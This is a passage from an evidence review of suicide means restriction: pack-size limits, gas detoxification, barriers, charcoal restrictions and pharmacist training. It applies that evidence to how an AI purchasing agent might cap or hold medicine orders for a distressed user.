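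Chidiac and colleagues followed 15,472 people in New South Wales who were admitted to hospital after a deliberate paracetamol overdose between 2011 and 2020, before the smaller packs were introduced. Almost 22% had at least one more such admission, and the risk was greatest in the first year. The researchers expect pack limits to make some overdoses less severe but doubt that they will prevent repeat overdoses, because limits don't address the mental illness or substance use that often contributes to an overdose. They recommend better care after people leave hospital.

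### What carries over to an agent's cap

Ruth's agent could buy one small pack of painkillers and no more. The British evidence supports doing this for every user, all the time, better than it supports starting after signs of distress. The law was meant to limit the medicine people had bought weeks or months earlier for a headache, when nobody had reason to worry about them. Capping Ruth's order only because of what she said on Tuesday would not affect the large pack the agent might have bought for her in the spring.

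An agent could also unintentionally defeat the purpose of a cap by buying painkillers the way it buys ordinary groceries. A user who asks for the best value may get the largest pack on sale, and one who asks the agent to keep painkillers in stock may get a new pack before finishing the last. To imitate the law, an agent would have to prefer small packs, turn off automatic reordering and track how much it had bought for the user over a period, as American pharmacies track each customer's decongestant purchases.

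In countries with pack-size limits, an agent buying from ordinary shops should already receive compliant packs. Its own cap would add only a limit on the number of packs, and there is little evidence that this alone helps. Britain introduced its voluntary limit per purchase together with the smaller packs, so studies of deaths cannot separate their effects. Ireland required shops to sell one pack at a time, and overdoses there were no smaller than in England. An agent's choice of pack size would matter more in a country without legal limits.

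An agent's cap would also work on a much smaller scale than the law. The 2013 estimate works out at about 68 fewer deaths a year in England and Wales, where the law applied to every shop. If one provider's agent bought 1% of the paracetamol there, and its cap worked as well as the law did, the cap would prevent less than one death a year. That could still justify a cap that barely inconveniences most users. People with chronic pain who need more could be referred to a pharmacist, as in Australia.

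Smaller packs seem to have reduced the danger of each overdose more than the number of overdoses, so the evidence doesn't suggest that a cap could replace a conversation. A provider that capped Ruth's order and said nothing would have done little about the reason she might overdose.

### What would settle the question

Researchers have argued for more than twenty years about whether the 1998 law reduced deaths, largely because nobody planned an evaluation before the law changed. Morgan and colleagues called for governments to build evaluations into such measures from the start, and Buckley and Gunnell, who disagreed with them about almost everything else, agreed. The most informative design would introduce smaller packs region by region, in random order, rather than on a single date. A general decline in poisoning would then appear in all regions at once, while a decline caused by the packs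 would appear in each region only after they were introduced there.

Australia changed its rules everywhere on the same day, so researchers there cannot use that design, but they can still improve on the British studies. They could publish their method before looking at the results and choose comparison medicines whose rules and prescribing stayed the same. They would need to count deaths as well as admissions and wait several years. The TGA gave manufacturers time to adjust, and some may have changed early, as British manufacturers did in 1998, but sales records should show when smaller packs reached the shelves. Linked hospital and death records like those in New South Wales would let researchers see whether the same people later came to harm in other ways.

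Morgan's objection would be much weaker if paracetamol deaths fell soon after the smaller packs arrived and deaths from the comparison medicines did not. If they all fell together, the 43% reduction would look more like part of a wider trend.

Agents buy too little medicine to detect an effect on deaths, but a provider could test an earlier step in the argument, that smaller packs lead people to buy less. It could give a random half of its users small packs and no automatic reordering, then compare how much painkiller each group bought through the agent over several months. The provider would also have to ask a sample of users what they had bought elsewhere, since purchases through the agent would fall even if people had bought the rest at the supermarket.

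## Do people use another method, or what they already have at home?

If Ruth is in danger and her agent holds back the painkiller, the hold protects her only if she doesn't get around it. She could turn to another method, get the same medicine from the corner shop or her bathroom cabinet, or wait until the hold ends. Researchers have studied all of these, though hardly ever in connection with online shopping.

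### What happened when Britain's gas became safer

Until the 1960s, many British homes cooked with poisonous gas made from coal. It accounted for 42% of men's suicides and 45% of women's in England and Wales between 1960 and 1964, according to the medical officer of health for Kensington & Chelsea Borough. The gas industry then switched to safer gas, mainly for commercial reasons. The change is a good test of whether people switch to another method because it reached every home on the network, and nobody could get the old gas from another supplier.

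Kreitman (1976), in *The coal gas story*, found that suicides by gas fell in every age group and both sexes as the gas became less toxic. He thought a simple causal explanation was likely and doubted that better psychiatric care or the work of charities could have produced such a change. But suicides by other methods generally rose, sharply in some groups.

Figures for England and Wales in Lim and colleagues' review of poison restrictions, which also covers gas, can be used to estimate how much of the benefit this rise could have cancelled. Of every 100 suicides in 1962–63, about 43 involved gas and 57 did not. By 1970–71, after adjusting for population, gas suicides had fallen to about 7 and suicides by other methods had risen to about 60, so the overall rate was a third lower. Another comparison in the review, over about ten years, puts the rise in other methods at 28%, which would take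 the 57 to 73. Even if all 16 extra deaths were due to switching, they would offset less than half of the fall in gas suicides.

Some groups switched methods more than others. *Method availability and the prevention of suicide* (Gunnell, Middleton and Frankel, 2000) examined suicides in England and Wales between 1950 and 1975. Among women and younger men, a rise in fatal overdoses partly offset the fall in gas suicides. Among older men, suicides by every other method fell and overdoses rose only slightly, even though doctors were prescribing them more of the medicines commonly involved in overdoses at the time. Access to another method was evidently not enough to make people use it, and the researchers suggest it also had to be acceptable to them.

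*Suicide In England and Wales 1861-2007* (2010) found that gas suicides rose rapidly after homes began to use gas at the end of the nineteenth century, with no evidence of a matching decline in other methods. Such a decline would be expected if people treated methods as interchangeable. The Great Depression makes the later part of that period harder to interpret, because suicide rose in all age groups in the 1930s.

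### Why other countries' figures are harder to read

Lim and colleagues could compare figures from thirteen countries that made their gas safer. Suicides by other methods rose in eight of them, fell in two and did not clearly change in three. The eight include England and Wales, which the review counts separately. For the other six, the review gives rates that show how much gas suicides fell and how much suicides by other methods rose.

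| Country and years compared | Fall in gas suicides per 100,000 people | Rise in suicides by other methods per 100,000 people |
|---|---|---|
| Scotland, 1962 to 1975 | 4.0 | 3.1 |
| West Germany, 1963 to 1976 | 2.2 | 4.5 |
| Netherlands, 1962 to 1973 | 1.4 | 3.4 |
| Australia, 1960 to 1970 | 0.8 | 2.5 |
| Belgium, 1968–72 to 1978–81 | 0.6 | 5.9 |
| Japan, 1969 to 1982 | 0.5 | 3.4 |

In every country except Scotland, suicides by other methods rose by more than gas suicides fell. Switching from gas cannot explain the whole rise, because people who would otherwise have used gas cannot account for more deaths than gas had caused. In Belgium the rise was almost ten times as large as the fall, so switching could explain at most about a tenth of it. Something else was pushing suicide up in these countries. The figures also cannot rule out full substitution, in which everyone who would have died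 by gas died by another method, because a rise that large could include any amount of switching.

Scotland is the most difficult case for supporters of means restriction. If switching caused the entire rise in deaths by other methods there, it offset about three-quarters of the deaths avoided.

Unemployment may explain part of the rise in British suicides by methods other than gas. In *Suicide, unemployment, and domestic gas detoxification in Britain*, Kreitman and Platt found that these suicides closely followed the unemployment rate between 1955 and 1980, with a correlation of 0.88, where 1 is a perfect match. Total suicides fell between 1962 and 1971 even though unemployment rose, which they attributed to the safer gas. On this account, some of the extra deaths by other methods would have happened even if the gas had not changed. However, two series that both rise for years will correlate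 even if they are unrelated, and the correlation was weaker, at 0.70, between 1964 and 1974. Kreitman and Platt thought the link was complex and probably indirect.

### Whether restrictions on other poisons led to switching

Lim and colleagues' review covers 62 studies from 26 countries, including the pesticide bans and pack-size limits discussed earlier. For 29 restrictions, they could compare suicide rates before and after. The median change was a fall of 1.18 per 100,000 people in suicides by the restricted poison and a fall of 0.09 in suicides by other methods. If people had simply switched methods, suicides by other methods should have risen by about as much as suicides by the restricted poison fell.

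That 0.09 excludes suicides by the restricted poison, so a value near zero suggests that most of the benefit remained. Purtle and colleagues mistakenly give it as the change in suicide by any method, which would mean that total suicides had hardly changed and that switching to other methods had cancelled nearly all the benefit.

The change in other methods varied widely around the median, though. In the middle half of cases, it ranged from a fall of 2.22 to a rise of 1.65, both larger than the typical effect of the restriction.

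Lim and colleagues also plotted one change against the other. They wrote that full substitution would give a line with a slope of −1. They found a slope of −0.06 (95% confidence interval −0.25 to 0.14) and concluded that any changes in other methods were coincidental. That conclusion is probably too strong. Their line predicts the change in the restricted poison from the change in other methods, which varied a great deal for unrelated reasons. That variation would pull the slope towards zero even if everyone had switched, so a slope well short of −1 does not rule out substantial substitution.

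The results for pesticides and medicines are more reassuring than those for gas. After pesticide restrictions, suicides by other methods fell in Germany and South Korea and did not clearly change in Finland, Crete, Inner Mongolia or Sri Lanka. Suicides by other methods did not rise after any of the medicine restrictions that the researchers could compare. After Britain limited painkiller pack sizes in 1998, the rate of suicide by other methods was 2% lower, which could be due to chance. In India, however, suicides by another method became much more common while pesticide suicides declined. The review found no studies from Africa or South America, and only four of its 62 studies used an interrupted time series.

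### Why the overall suicide rate is a weak test

Sceptics reasonably ask whether a restriction lowers the total number of suicides, since that figure would capture every kind of switching, but most restrictions have too small an effect to show up in it. The 2013 evaluation of the British pack limits estimated about 68 fewer paracetamol deaths a year in England and Wales. Lim and colleagues give the total number of suicides there in 1997 as 4,830, so the limits would have lowered it by 1.4%. Chance alone can move a total of that size by about 140 in either direction from one year to the next, and changes in unemployment, drinking or medical care can move it further, so a real benefit could go undetected in the national rate.

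Britain's gas is the exception because it was involved in more than two-fifths of all suicides. When a method accounts for a small share, deaths by other methods are a better guide to whether people switched than total suicides are, especially if researchers check for a rise that begins with the restriction and occurs in the same groups of people.

Death counts are also a poor measure of how many people switch methods, because they leave out people who switch and survive and people who give up the attempt. A restriction can therefore save many lives even if a good number of people look for an alternative.

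Many people evidently did not find another way to die after these restrictions, so the common objection that anyone determined to die will find one is unconvincing in the case of Ruth's agent. But each restriction covered a whole country, and one agent's refusal has a much narrower reach.

### Going somewhere else for the same thing

The best evidence on displacement comes from barriers at bridges and similar places. According to Purtle and colleagues, a pooled analysis of earlier studies found that yearly deaths fell by 86% where barriers went up and rose by 44% at sites nearby. Across all the sites in those cities, deaths were 28% lower.

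Those percentages are consistent if the sites with barriers had accounted for a little over half of the deaths. Of every 100 deaths before the barriers, about 55 would have been at those sites and 45 nearby. Afterwards, there would be about 8 at those sites and 64 nearby. On these rough figures, the 19 extra deaths nearby offset about two-fifths of the 47 avoided.

A later analysis of seven studies, cited by Steeg and colleagues, put the rise at other sites at 46%, almost the same as the earlier figure. The margin of error ran from a 16% fall to a rise of more than 150%, so the analysis neither established nor ruled out displacement. Doors on railway platforms did not seem to move deaths to other stations, but there are few studies of this.

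Displacement would probably be greater for an ordinary painkiller than for a bridge. Another bridge may be miles away and may not mean the same to the person, whereas many shops sell the same painkillers. A declined order would be harder to replace if few shops sold the product. It would also be much harder to replace for someone who cannot easily leave the house, but that person would suffer most from a mistaken refusal.

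### What people already have at home

Ruth may not need to buy anything. *Self-poisoning with paracetamol in England* examined where the medicine had come from in 127 cases at a general hospital in Oxford. Between May and December 2022, clinicians there asked everyone they assessed after an overdose of paracetamol alone whether they had bought it for that purpose. Ninety-eight people (77%) had used what was already at home, 22 (17%) had bought it for the overdose, and 7 (6%) had done both.

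People who had bought any of the medicine were in more danger than those who had used only what was at home. They scored higher on a standard measure of suicidal intent, averaging 11.2 compared with 6.8, and their overdoses were about twice as large on average. Hospital staff gave an antidote to 71% of them, compared with 43% of those who had used only what was at home.

The largest share of overdoses that agents could affect by holding back orders is the proportion that involve a purchase made for the act, multiplied by the proportion of those purchases made through agents. In Oxford, the first proportion was 29 out of 127, or 23%. If agents handled 1% of these purchases, holding orders could affect at most 0.23% of overdoses. At 10% the maximum would be 2.3%, and at 50% it would be about 11%.

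The real share would be lower. A hold that depends on signs of distress reaches only people who have shown them to the agent. If half had done so, each figure would halve. Some of the people reached would also still go to a shop or wait for the hold to end.

However, a hold could matter somewhat more for severe cases than the ceiling suggests, because the ceiling counts all cases equally and purchases were more common in serious overdoses. People who had bought some or all of the medicine made up 23% of the patients but about a third of those who received the antidote.

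The Oxford patients are not typical of everyone at risk. Nearly four in five were aged 12 to 24, and children are less likely to buy medicine or to have an agent that can. All had reached hospital, so the study cannot show where people who died got their medicine. People may also have had more medicine at home than usual because of the pandemic. In an earlier study at the same hospital, limited to larger overdoses, 53% had used a home supply, which would make the share involving a purchase roughly double that in the Oxford study.

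The large share of supplies that came from home strengthens the earlier case for agents that buy small packs and don't reorder automatically. The Oxford researchers recommend keeping only small amounts at home and storing them securely, especially where someone in the family has harmed themselves before. Ruth's assistant could raise this on Tuesday evening by asking if she would like someone she trusts to look after the household's medicines for a while. The question would concern supplies already at home, the most common source in the Oxford study, and would not interfere with an order.

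### How long people think about it first

Many people act quickly once a crisis begins. In *The Duration of the Suicidal Process*, Deisenhammer, Ing and colleagues (2009) interviewed 82 patients at a hospital in Innsbruck, Austria, within three days of a suicide attempt. Of these patients, 48% said that ten minutes or less had passed between the first thought of suicide in that crisis and the attempt, and 74% said the same of the time between deciding and acting. *When?*, from Harvard's Means Matter, describes an American study of people who had nearly died in an attempt. In that study, 24% reported less than five minutes between decision and attempt, and another 47% reported an hour or less.

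A crisis may be short even when the history behind it is long. *The forever decision* (2024), a study based on accounts from people who survived a suicide attempt, describes a process that often spans years, and some people had begun preparing years ahead. The Innsbruck researchers asked only about the latest crisis, so both findings can be true of the same person. In *Exploring the ambivalence model of suicidality among Iranian patients*, 12 people, 80% of those interviewed, described the decision as sudden, but many had been torn for some time beforehand. Two mentioned something they came across at that moment, such as medicine left out in the kitchen.

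Supporters of delays often cite how short these crises are, which mostly strengthens the case for keeping fewer lethal means at home, because a person who acts within ten minutes cannot be waiting for a parcel. People who order something for a suicide attempt have usually been thinking about it for longer, and they seem to be in greater danger. Innsbruck patients whose crisis had lasted more than ten minutes and Oxford patients who had gone out and bought medicine both scored higher for suicidal intent. An agent's hold would therefore mainly affect people whose wish to die lasts longer than the ten-minute figure suggests.

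People who could use another method may still change their minds. Feelings can shift within days, although studies that track them several times a day have had mixed results. *Suicidal Ideation After Discharge From Psychiatric Hospital* followed 36 patients for ten days. The average strength of their suicidal thoughts stayed fairly level, and most of the variation was between patients. But *A Systematic Review of Ecological Momentary Assessment Procedures of Self-Harm* describes a study of ten adolescents whose wish to die varied significantly over hours, days and weeks. Both groups were small and already in treatment. The results suggest that a day's delay would outlast the danger for some people but not others.

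Company could make the wait more useful. Of the Innsbruck patients, 77% had been in touch with someone between the first thought and the attempt, most often by telephone, and 16 of those 63 people had mentioned their wish to die. Few had contact with a professional. *When to quit* points out that waiting gives time for help to arrive or for second thoughts, but can feel harder and harder to bear while the distress goes on. A hold that leaves Ruth alone with a notice on her screen makes the wait harder, but including an offer to ring her sister might make it easier.

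### Whether surviving one crisis means surviving

A delay would achieve little if it only postponed deaths. In 1978, the psychologist Richard Seiden published a follow-up of 515 people whom others had stopped from ending their lives at an American bridge. About 94% were still alive or had died of natural causes. Their situation is close to that of someone whose purchase fails, since they were prevented from making an attempt, but they were stopped by another person rather than by software.

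The danger also continues after the crisis. Deisenhammer and colleagues cite earlier research in which 2% of people who attempted suicide died by suicide within a year, with the highest risk in the first six months. Although 98% did not, 2% is well over a hundred times the usual yearly rate in a country like Britain. A provider that held Ruth's order for a day and then did nothing more would have covered very little of the period of higher risk.

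### What waiting periods for guns show

American waiting periods, which make gun buyers wait some days to collect their purchase, are the closest thing to an agent's delay that anyone has evaluated. RAND found moderate evidence that these laws reduce firearm suicides, but Purtle and colleagues note that this finding rests on two studies. The evidence on total suicides is limited, which could mean that some people switched to another method, or only that the total is hard to change. Steeg and colleagues mention another study in which states with background checks or waiting periods for handguns had fewer firearm suicides, but the reviewers who assessed it had very low certainty in the result because those states differed from others in many ways.

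Waiting-period laws for guns have two advantages over an agent's hold on an order. They bind every licensed dealer in the state, so a buyer cannot avoid the wait by going to another shop. They also apply to everyone, so nobody has to judge which buyers are at risk. But they do not delay access for people who already own a gun, just as an agent's hold does not delay access to medication people already have at home.

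### Hours, days or weeks

A hold of a few hours matters when a courier can deliver within the hour, because the product is then almost as quick to get as something already at home. The hold adds little if the order would have arrived the next day anyway. An agent could remove most of the risk from fast delivery by choosing ordinary delivery for listed items after signs of distress. Ruth would still get her painkiller, delivered with the bread on Thursday.

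A hold of a day or two would give more people time to reconsider, but the dates in *Scott* suggest its limits. According to the complaints that Whitener summarised, one buyer died five days after the product was delivered, another within four days, and a third after about ten weeks. The fourth died three days after ordering. The first buyer had the product at home for five days, so the wish to die either lasted that long or came back. The dates don't show whether any of the four would have lost that wish during a hold or would only have started waiting later.

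A delay is least likely to have helped in the ten-week case. If that person bought the product in one crisis and used it in another, holding the order for several days would only have made it arrive later. Refusing the order might have helped, and so might offering to return the product or dispose of it safely during the weeks it lay unused.

Holding an order for weeks might cover more of these cases, but displacement then becomes a larger problem. Someone may wait a day for a painkiller, but will go to a shop rather than wait a month, whether they have a headache or are in danger. A single agent therefore gains little by holding an order for a widely sold product for more than a day or two, and a longer delay further inconveniences people with headaches. For a product with no household use, a long delay has no clear advantage over declining the order.

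### Evidence that would answer these questions

Researchers can learn little more about method substitution from national death rates. They could learn more by following individuals. Linked hospital and death records would show whether people who had once used a restricted method later used a different one, and whether this became more common after the restriction. If it did not, the extra deaths by other methods in countries such as Belgium would look like part of a wider trend.

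Displacement between shops should be easier to measure, because shops keep records. When one large retailer stops selling a listed item or limits the quantity it sells, researchers could check whether competitors' sales of that item rise in the same towns and weeks. They would need sales data from the retailers, with customers' names removed. If competitors' sales rose by as much as the first retailer's fell, it would mean that a single provider's rule achieves almost nothing for that product.

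Hospitals elsewhere could ask patients where they got the means, as Oxford's clinicians did, and also whether they used a shop, a website or an AI agent. Coroners could record the same for people who died, along with the dates of order and delivery. The time between those dates and the death would show how many deaths a hold of one day, three days or three weeks could have affected.

Only an experiment could show whether a delay changes what people do. A provider could invite users to agree to a hold in advance, as with the precommitment settings described earlier, and randomly give those who agree a shorter or longer one. Everyone would get the same offer of help. The provider could then count how many orders people dropped and later ask them whether they had bought the item elsewhere. Most users would have wanted the item for an ordinary reason, so the trial would need many users and independent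 oversight. If longer holds didn't lead people to drop more orders, or only led them to buy the item elsewhere, the case for anything beyond a brief pause would be weak.

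## What pharmacy and shop staff can prevent

Pharmacists and shop assistants already pause some sales, so their work is the closest precedent for an agent that does the same. They can ask what a medicine is for, sell one pack instead of three, or keep a product behind the counter so that customers have to ask for it. A pharmacist can also refuse a sale, or take the customer to a private room and ring a doctor. Researchers have often asked pharmacy staff how confident they feel doing this, but have rarely counted deaths. The best-known study that did count them took place in ordinary shops, where the staff did not know they were helping to prevent suicide.

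### How often customers tell a pharmacist

Pharmacists meet people at risk fairly often. In *Survey of Australian and Canadian Community Pharmacists' Experiences With Patients at Risk*, 85% of 396 pharmacists had dealt with at least one, and 66% had heard a patient volunteer suicidal thoughts. Carpenter, Lavigne and Colmenares report in *Community pharmacy staff interactions with patients who have risk factors* that about a fifth of pharmacy staff in North Carolina said a patient had asked them for a lethal quantity of medicine. Such a request is at least as clear a warning as the plainer message imagined for Ruth.

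Pharmacy staff seldom ask patients about suicide. Gorton, Berry and colleagues (2023) surveyed 403 pharmacy staff in England for *Experience and attitudes of pharmacy teams towards suicide prevention*. Although 71% had dealt with a patient about suicide, only 6% had ever asked a patient about it directly, and 11% had any training in the subject. Witry and Carpenter (2023) surveyed pharmacists in Iowa for *Community pharmacist encounters with patients displaying suicide warning signs*. Of the 161 who responded, 96% had met patients who seemed distressed. Only 21% had asked a patient about suicide, though this was more than in England.

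Both surveys probably make the profession look better than it is. Fewer than one in five of the Iowa pharmacists replied, and the English staff were about to watch an optional video on suicide, so people interested in the subject were more likely to take part.

### What training changes

Gatekeeper training teaches people who are not mental health specialists to notice warning signs, ask about suicide and refer people to help. Washington was the only American state that required pharmacists to take it, according to a review cited in *Current and potential contributions of community pharmacy teams to self-harm*, and they had until the end of 2018 to complete it.

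Staff reliably feel better prepared after suicide prevention training. *Pharmacist gatekeeper interventions for suicide prevention* (Zhou and Mohamed, 2025) identified eight relevant studies from the previous ten years. In one, 139 American student pharmacists responded to imaginary patients, and the share who acknowledged the patient's feelings rose from 41% to 82%. Other gains are smaller. In *Does video e-learning improve pharmacy teams' attitudes and preparedness towards suicide prevention?* (2023), 147 staff watched a video, and their average attitude score improved from 31.2 to 28.4 on a scale of 14 to 70, where lower is better.

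None of the eight studies measured whether patients were safer. Zhou and Mohamed point out that drug-related suicides in the United States fell by 6% in 2018 and 7% in 2019, after researchers developed an online course for pharmacy staff, and suggest that such training may work. The timing is very weak evidence, because a national rate cannot show what a course achieved without data on how many staff took it and what they then did for their patients. *Population- and Community-Based Interventions to Prevent Suicide*, a review of 47 studies of many kinds of prevention, found it unclear whether gatekeeper training for any group prevents suicide.

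Newer trials use stronger designs but still measure outcomes for staff rather than patients. The University of North Carolina's *PHARM-S.A.V.E.S* trial randomly assigned staff to training or a control group and tested them with simulated patients. *The impact of an online suicide prevention training program* (Carpenter, Stover and Shackley, 2026) describes a larger trial that randomised whole pharmacies, again to study staff. Washington's deadline could let researchers study patients by comparing poisoning deaths there with deaths in similar states that had no such requirement.

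In a trial reported in *Lifeguard Pharmacy*, Solomon, Barnes and colleagues (2026) randomly chose eight of 12 pharmacies in Lincolnshire, England, to offer help with suicidal thoughts and domestic abuse. The other four carried on as usual. The eight had trained staff, a consultation guide and a system for referring people according to urgency. Over six months they identified 24 people, 15 of whom had suicidal thoughts. The four control pharmacies identified two, one of whom had suicidal thoughts. Each trained pharmacy therefore identified about one suicidal person every three months, compared with one every two years in each control pharmacy.

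Some of this difference may reflect better record-keeping, since the trained staff knew exactly what to log. The trial also could not show whether anyone was safer afterwards, because the researchers obtained full data from only four of the 24 people. Its most useful finding for an agent is that staff started 22 of the 24 conversations, even though customers could hand over a cue card to ask for help discreetly. An assistant that waits for Ruth to ask for help may therefore never offer it.

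### Counting packs and checking ages

Enforcing quantity and age limits is much easier for staff than talking to a customer about suicide, but shops still do it unevenly. Researchers posing as customers in Britain and Ireland have repeatedly found shops that sold more painkillers at once than the rules or voluntary guidance allowed. A busy cashier may not know the limit or may not want to argue about it. Software would enforce quantity limits better than most people, and many tills already do so automatically.

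Age limits are less common. Since 2011, people in Denmark have had to be 18 to buy ordinary painkillers without a prescription. Hospital admissions for poisoning among under-18s then fell by 17%. Comparing this with admissions among people slightly over 18, whom the rule didn't affect, can help show whether the age limit caused the fall. The comparison matters because when Denmark cut pack sizes in 2013, poisonings with unrestricted medicines fell too.

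An age limit cannot keep young people from medicine their parents have already bought, the usual source among the mostly young patients in the Oxford study. Agents also make the limit harder to enforce, because a teenager may be using a parent's account. A face scan at payment would show that the parent approved the basket, but a parent approving 30 groceries from a phone could easily miss one item a child had added.

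### What happened when shops locked charcoal away

In *Restricting the means of suicide by charcoal burning*, Yip, Law and colleagues (2010) tested whether a small obstacle in shops could prevent deaths. They compared two neighbouring districts of Hong Kong, each with just over half a million residents. In Tuen Mun, 40 shops from five retail chains took barbecue charcoal off their open shelves for a year from July 2006, and customers had to ask an assistant to fetch a pack from a locked container. Shops in Yuen Long displayed it as usual.

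The researchers wanted a measure that would cover every customer, partly because doctors had less chance of identifying people at risk of dying by this method. Those who died this way were less likely than others to have a history of mental illness. Managers told staff the change was purely administrative, and nobody announced it to the public. Getting a pack took about ten minutes on average. Sales fell slightly, and no customer made a serious complaint.

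| Suicides among residents | Year before | Trial year |
|---|---|---|
| Tuen Mun, involving charcoal | 21 | 10 |
| Tuen Mun, other methods | 67 | 50 |
| Yuen Long, involving charcoal | 16 | 23 |
| Yuen Long, other methods | 51 | 43 |

The rate of suicides involving charcoal fell by 53.5% in Tuen Mun, from 4.3 to 2.0 per 100,000 people, a statistically significant drop. In Yuen Long the rate rose from 3.0 to 4.3, which could have been chance. People in Tuen Mun do not seem to have switched to other methods.

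Yip and colleagues' figures show 28 fewer suicides in Tuen Mun, but methods the trial did not restrict accounted for 17 of that reduction. They nevertheless attributed the district's better overall result mainly to the fall in charcoal deaths. Something else was evidently reducing suicide in Tuen Mun that year, or the year before had been unusually bad. Either could also explain some of the 11 fewer charcoal deaths. Still, charcoal deaths fell by about half, compared with a quarter for other methods, so the locked containers may well have helped.

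With only one district in each group, the trial cannot separate the effect of the containers from anything else that happened in Tuen Mun. Yuen Long, the comparison district, also had only 23 deaths, while a trial would need roughly 150 in its comparison group to have an 80% chance of detecting a 30% fall. At Hong Kong's average rate, reaching that number would take about 20 months with half the territory in each group, and somewhat longer to allow for differences between districts.

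New Taipei City, Taiwan, which has 3.9 million people, introduced the same measure in May 2012. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2015) followed it for 20 months in *Assessing the Efficacy of Restricting Access to Barbecue Charcoal for Suicide Prevention*. The rate of charcoal suicides fell by 37%, or by 30% after they allowed for wider trends (95% confidence interval 14% to 44%). Suicides by other methods hardly changed. They estimated that the measure saved 91 lives, even though many small shops did not take part.

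Chen and colleagues compared New Taipei City with two cities that had no restriction, and the result depends heavily on which city is used. The 30% figure is relative to Kaohsiung, about 400 kilometres away. In neighbouring Taipei City, the rate also fell by more than a quarter, from 3.5 to 2.5 per 100,000. The researchers did not find that fall statistically significant, but based on their counts, chance could also explain the difference between New Taipei City and Taipei City. Suicides by this method may have been declining across the whole area. The measure may also have helped some Taipei City residents, since people shop across the boundary, in which case comparing the two cities understates its effect.

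Steeg and colleagues report that all three studies of charcoal sales in one review found fewer deaths, but the reviewers rated the certainty of this evidence as low. Such evidence is rated low partly because nobody randomised a large number of places, so other local changes could explain the results. A low rating means better research might well change the estimate.

The Hong Kong shops did not keep the voluntary restriction in place, even though it had caused no serious complaints. The University of Hong Kong later published Yip's appeal for supermarkets to reinstate it. This is a reason to doubt that providers of AI purchasing agents would maintain a voluntary restriction indefinitely without a legal duty.

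### Which part of the obstacle might have worked

The locked containers changed at least three things at once: customers no longer came across the product on a shelf, they had to wait, and they had to ask another person for it. If the containers did prevent deaths, the trial cannot show which of these changes mattered. It does rule out screening by staff as the explanation, because staff did not know the purpose of the change and so had no reason to question customers or look for signs of distress.

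This matters for Ruth's agent because ordering through software already changes all three. She sees no shelf, though the agent may suggest products she did not ask for. She usually waits much longer than ten minutes for a delivery, and she deals with nobody. If the wait protected people in Hong Kong, ordinary delivery already provides one. But if they were protected by contact with a person, an agent removes that protection, and a notice on her screen may not replace it.

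Charcoal is also easier to restrict than painkillers. Most buyers in Hong Kong wanted it for a barbecue and could wait ten minutes. The trial therefore gives stronger support for adding steps to purchases that are rarely urgent than for delaying the sale of headache medicine.

### When a pharmacist could have acted

Prescription records give some idea of how often a pharmacist had a chance to intervene. *The relative toxicity of medicines detected after poisoning suicide deaths in Australia* (Lim, Buckley and colleagues, 2025) examined 2,132 suicides by medicine poisoning between 2013 and 2019. The researchers linked 96% of the people to records of subsidised prescriptions and checked whether a pharmacy had dispensed the medicines involved to each person in the 12 months before death.

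When antidepressants were involved in these deaths, a pharmacy had dispensed them to the person within the past year in 86% of cases on average. The average was 77% for antipsychotics and between 53% and 61% for three other classes of medicine. So in most of these deaths, a pharmacist had given the person at least one of the medicines during that year. The remaining cases may have involved old supplies, private prescriptions or medicine meant for someone else in the household.

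These figures show that pharmacists had opportunities to intervene, but not how many deaths they could have prevented. The figures cover a year, and someone who collected a prescription in January may have been well until October. The researchers recommend measures that do not require a pharmacist to spot the crisis, such as handing over some medicines in small, regular instalments and monitoring prescriptions as pharmacies dispense them. Instalments also bring the patient back to the same counter, where someone may notice a change.

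Little of this would come through a purchasing agent at present. OpenAI's rules bar merchants from listing prescription-only medicines, and the Australian prescription records leave out medicines bought without a prescription, such as Ruth's painkiller. Pharmacists have their best opportunities with patients who return every month for prescribed medicine. If agents begin to collect repeat prescriptions, those patients may stop visiting the counter, and some of the opportunities will disappear.

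### How online pharmacies make the same checks

When a customer in Britain orders a medicine online that only pharmacies may sell, a short form usually replaces the conversation with pharmacy staff. The customer states who the medicine is for, their symptoms and what else they take. A pharmacist reviews the answers before the order is sent, and can write to the customer, reduce the quantity or cancel the order. For the small packs of painkillers that any shop may sell, the only check is often a cap on quantity.

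A pharmacist reading a form relies on the customer to answer truthfully and cannot see them hesitate. Britain's pharmacy regulator, the General Pharmaceutical Council, acknowledged this limit when it tightened its guidance in February 2025. It expects that for higher-risk prescriptions, including those for medicines open to misuse or overdose, the prescriber should not rely on a questionnaire alone and should verify what the person has said, for instance by speaking to them or contacting their doctor.

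Agents could make even the form a less effective safeguard. Some, like Muse, fill out forms for their users, so an agent might answer the pharmacy's questions from what it has stored about Ruth and never show them to her. The pharmacist would then be reviewing the agent's answers instead of Ruth's. A pharmacy could require customers to answer the health questions themselves, and a careful agent should stop and pass the questions to the customer without being told.

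This arrangement also suggests an option between filling and refusing an order that worries a provider. The agent could send orders for listed items to an online pharmacy instead of a general shop, so that a pharmacist reviews the sale. That review would be much more useful if the pharmacist knew about Tuesday's conversation, but Ruth would have to agree to share it.

### A pharmacist and an agent compared

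| | Pharmacist | Purchasing agent |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Years of training in medicines, but often none in suicide prevention | Its provider may train it to respond to distress, and can test every new version |
| Accountability | Holds a personal registration that a regulator can remove | Holds none, so responsibility falls on a company, and courts have not settled how far |
| Knowledge of the customer | Sees the person and may know their prescriptions, but not what they said last night | May have last night's conversation and past orders, but usually cannot see the person |
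| Ability to refer | Can use a private room, ring a doctor and stay until help comes | Can offer a crisis line at any hour, but cannot stay with anyone |
| Human presence | May comfort some customers and embarrass others | Offers privacy, but is easier to dismiss |

An agent is more consistent than pharmacy staff. It can ask the same question at any hour and time of year, and it will not avoid the subject out of embarrassment, as many staff seem to. But a mistake in its rules would affect every user at once, while a pharmacist's poor judgement is limited to one shop.

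Personal accountability is harder to reproduce. A pharmacist who refuses a sale can explain why and change her mind after hearing the customer's reply, and the customer can report her by name to her regulator. Ruth could complain to her agent's provider, but probably not to anyone who had made a decision about her order.

Having to ask someone for a product might make a person in danger pause, and a kind reply might lead to a conversation, but embarrassment can also keep people quiet. In a 2014 experiment, Gale Lucas and colleagues had people talk to an animated interviewer. Those who believed that a computer was running it were less afraid to disclose things about themselves, and showed more sadness, than those who believed that a person was. Ruth might therefore tell her assistant more than she would tell a pharmacist, but the experiment did not test whether a question from an assistant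 would make someone reconsider a purchase.

### What an agent could borrow, and how to test it

Limits on quantity should transfer well to AI agents, since they depend on counting. Tests with simulated patients should too. A provider could run hundreds of invented customers through its agent, some in danger and most wanting something for a headache, and have clinicians judge what the agent said and whether it placed the order. That would be more informative than the surveys of pharmacists because it would measure what the agent does, though it wouldn't show that real people were safer.

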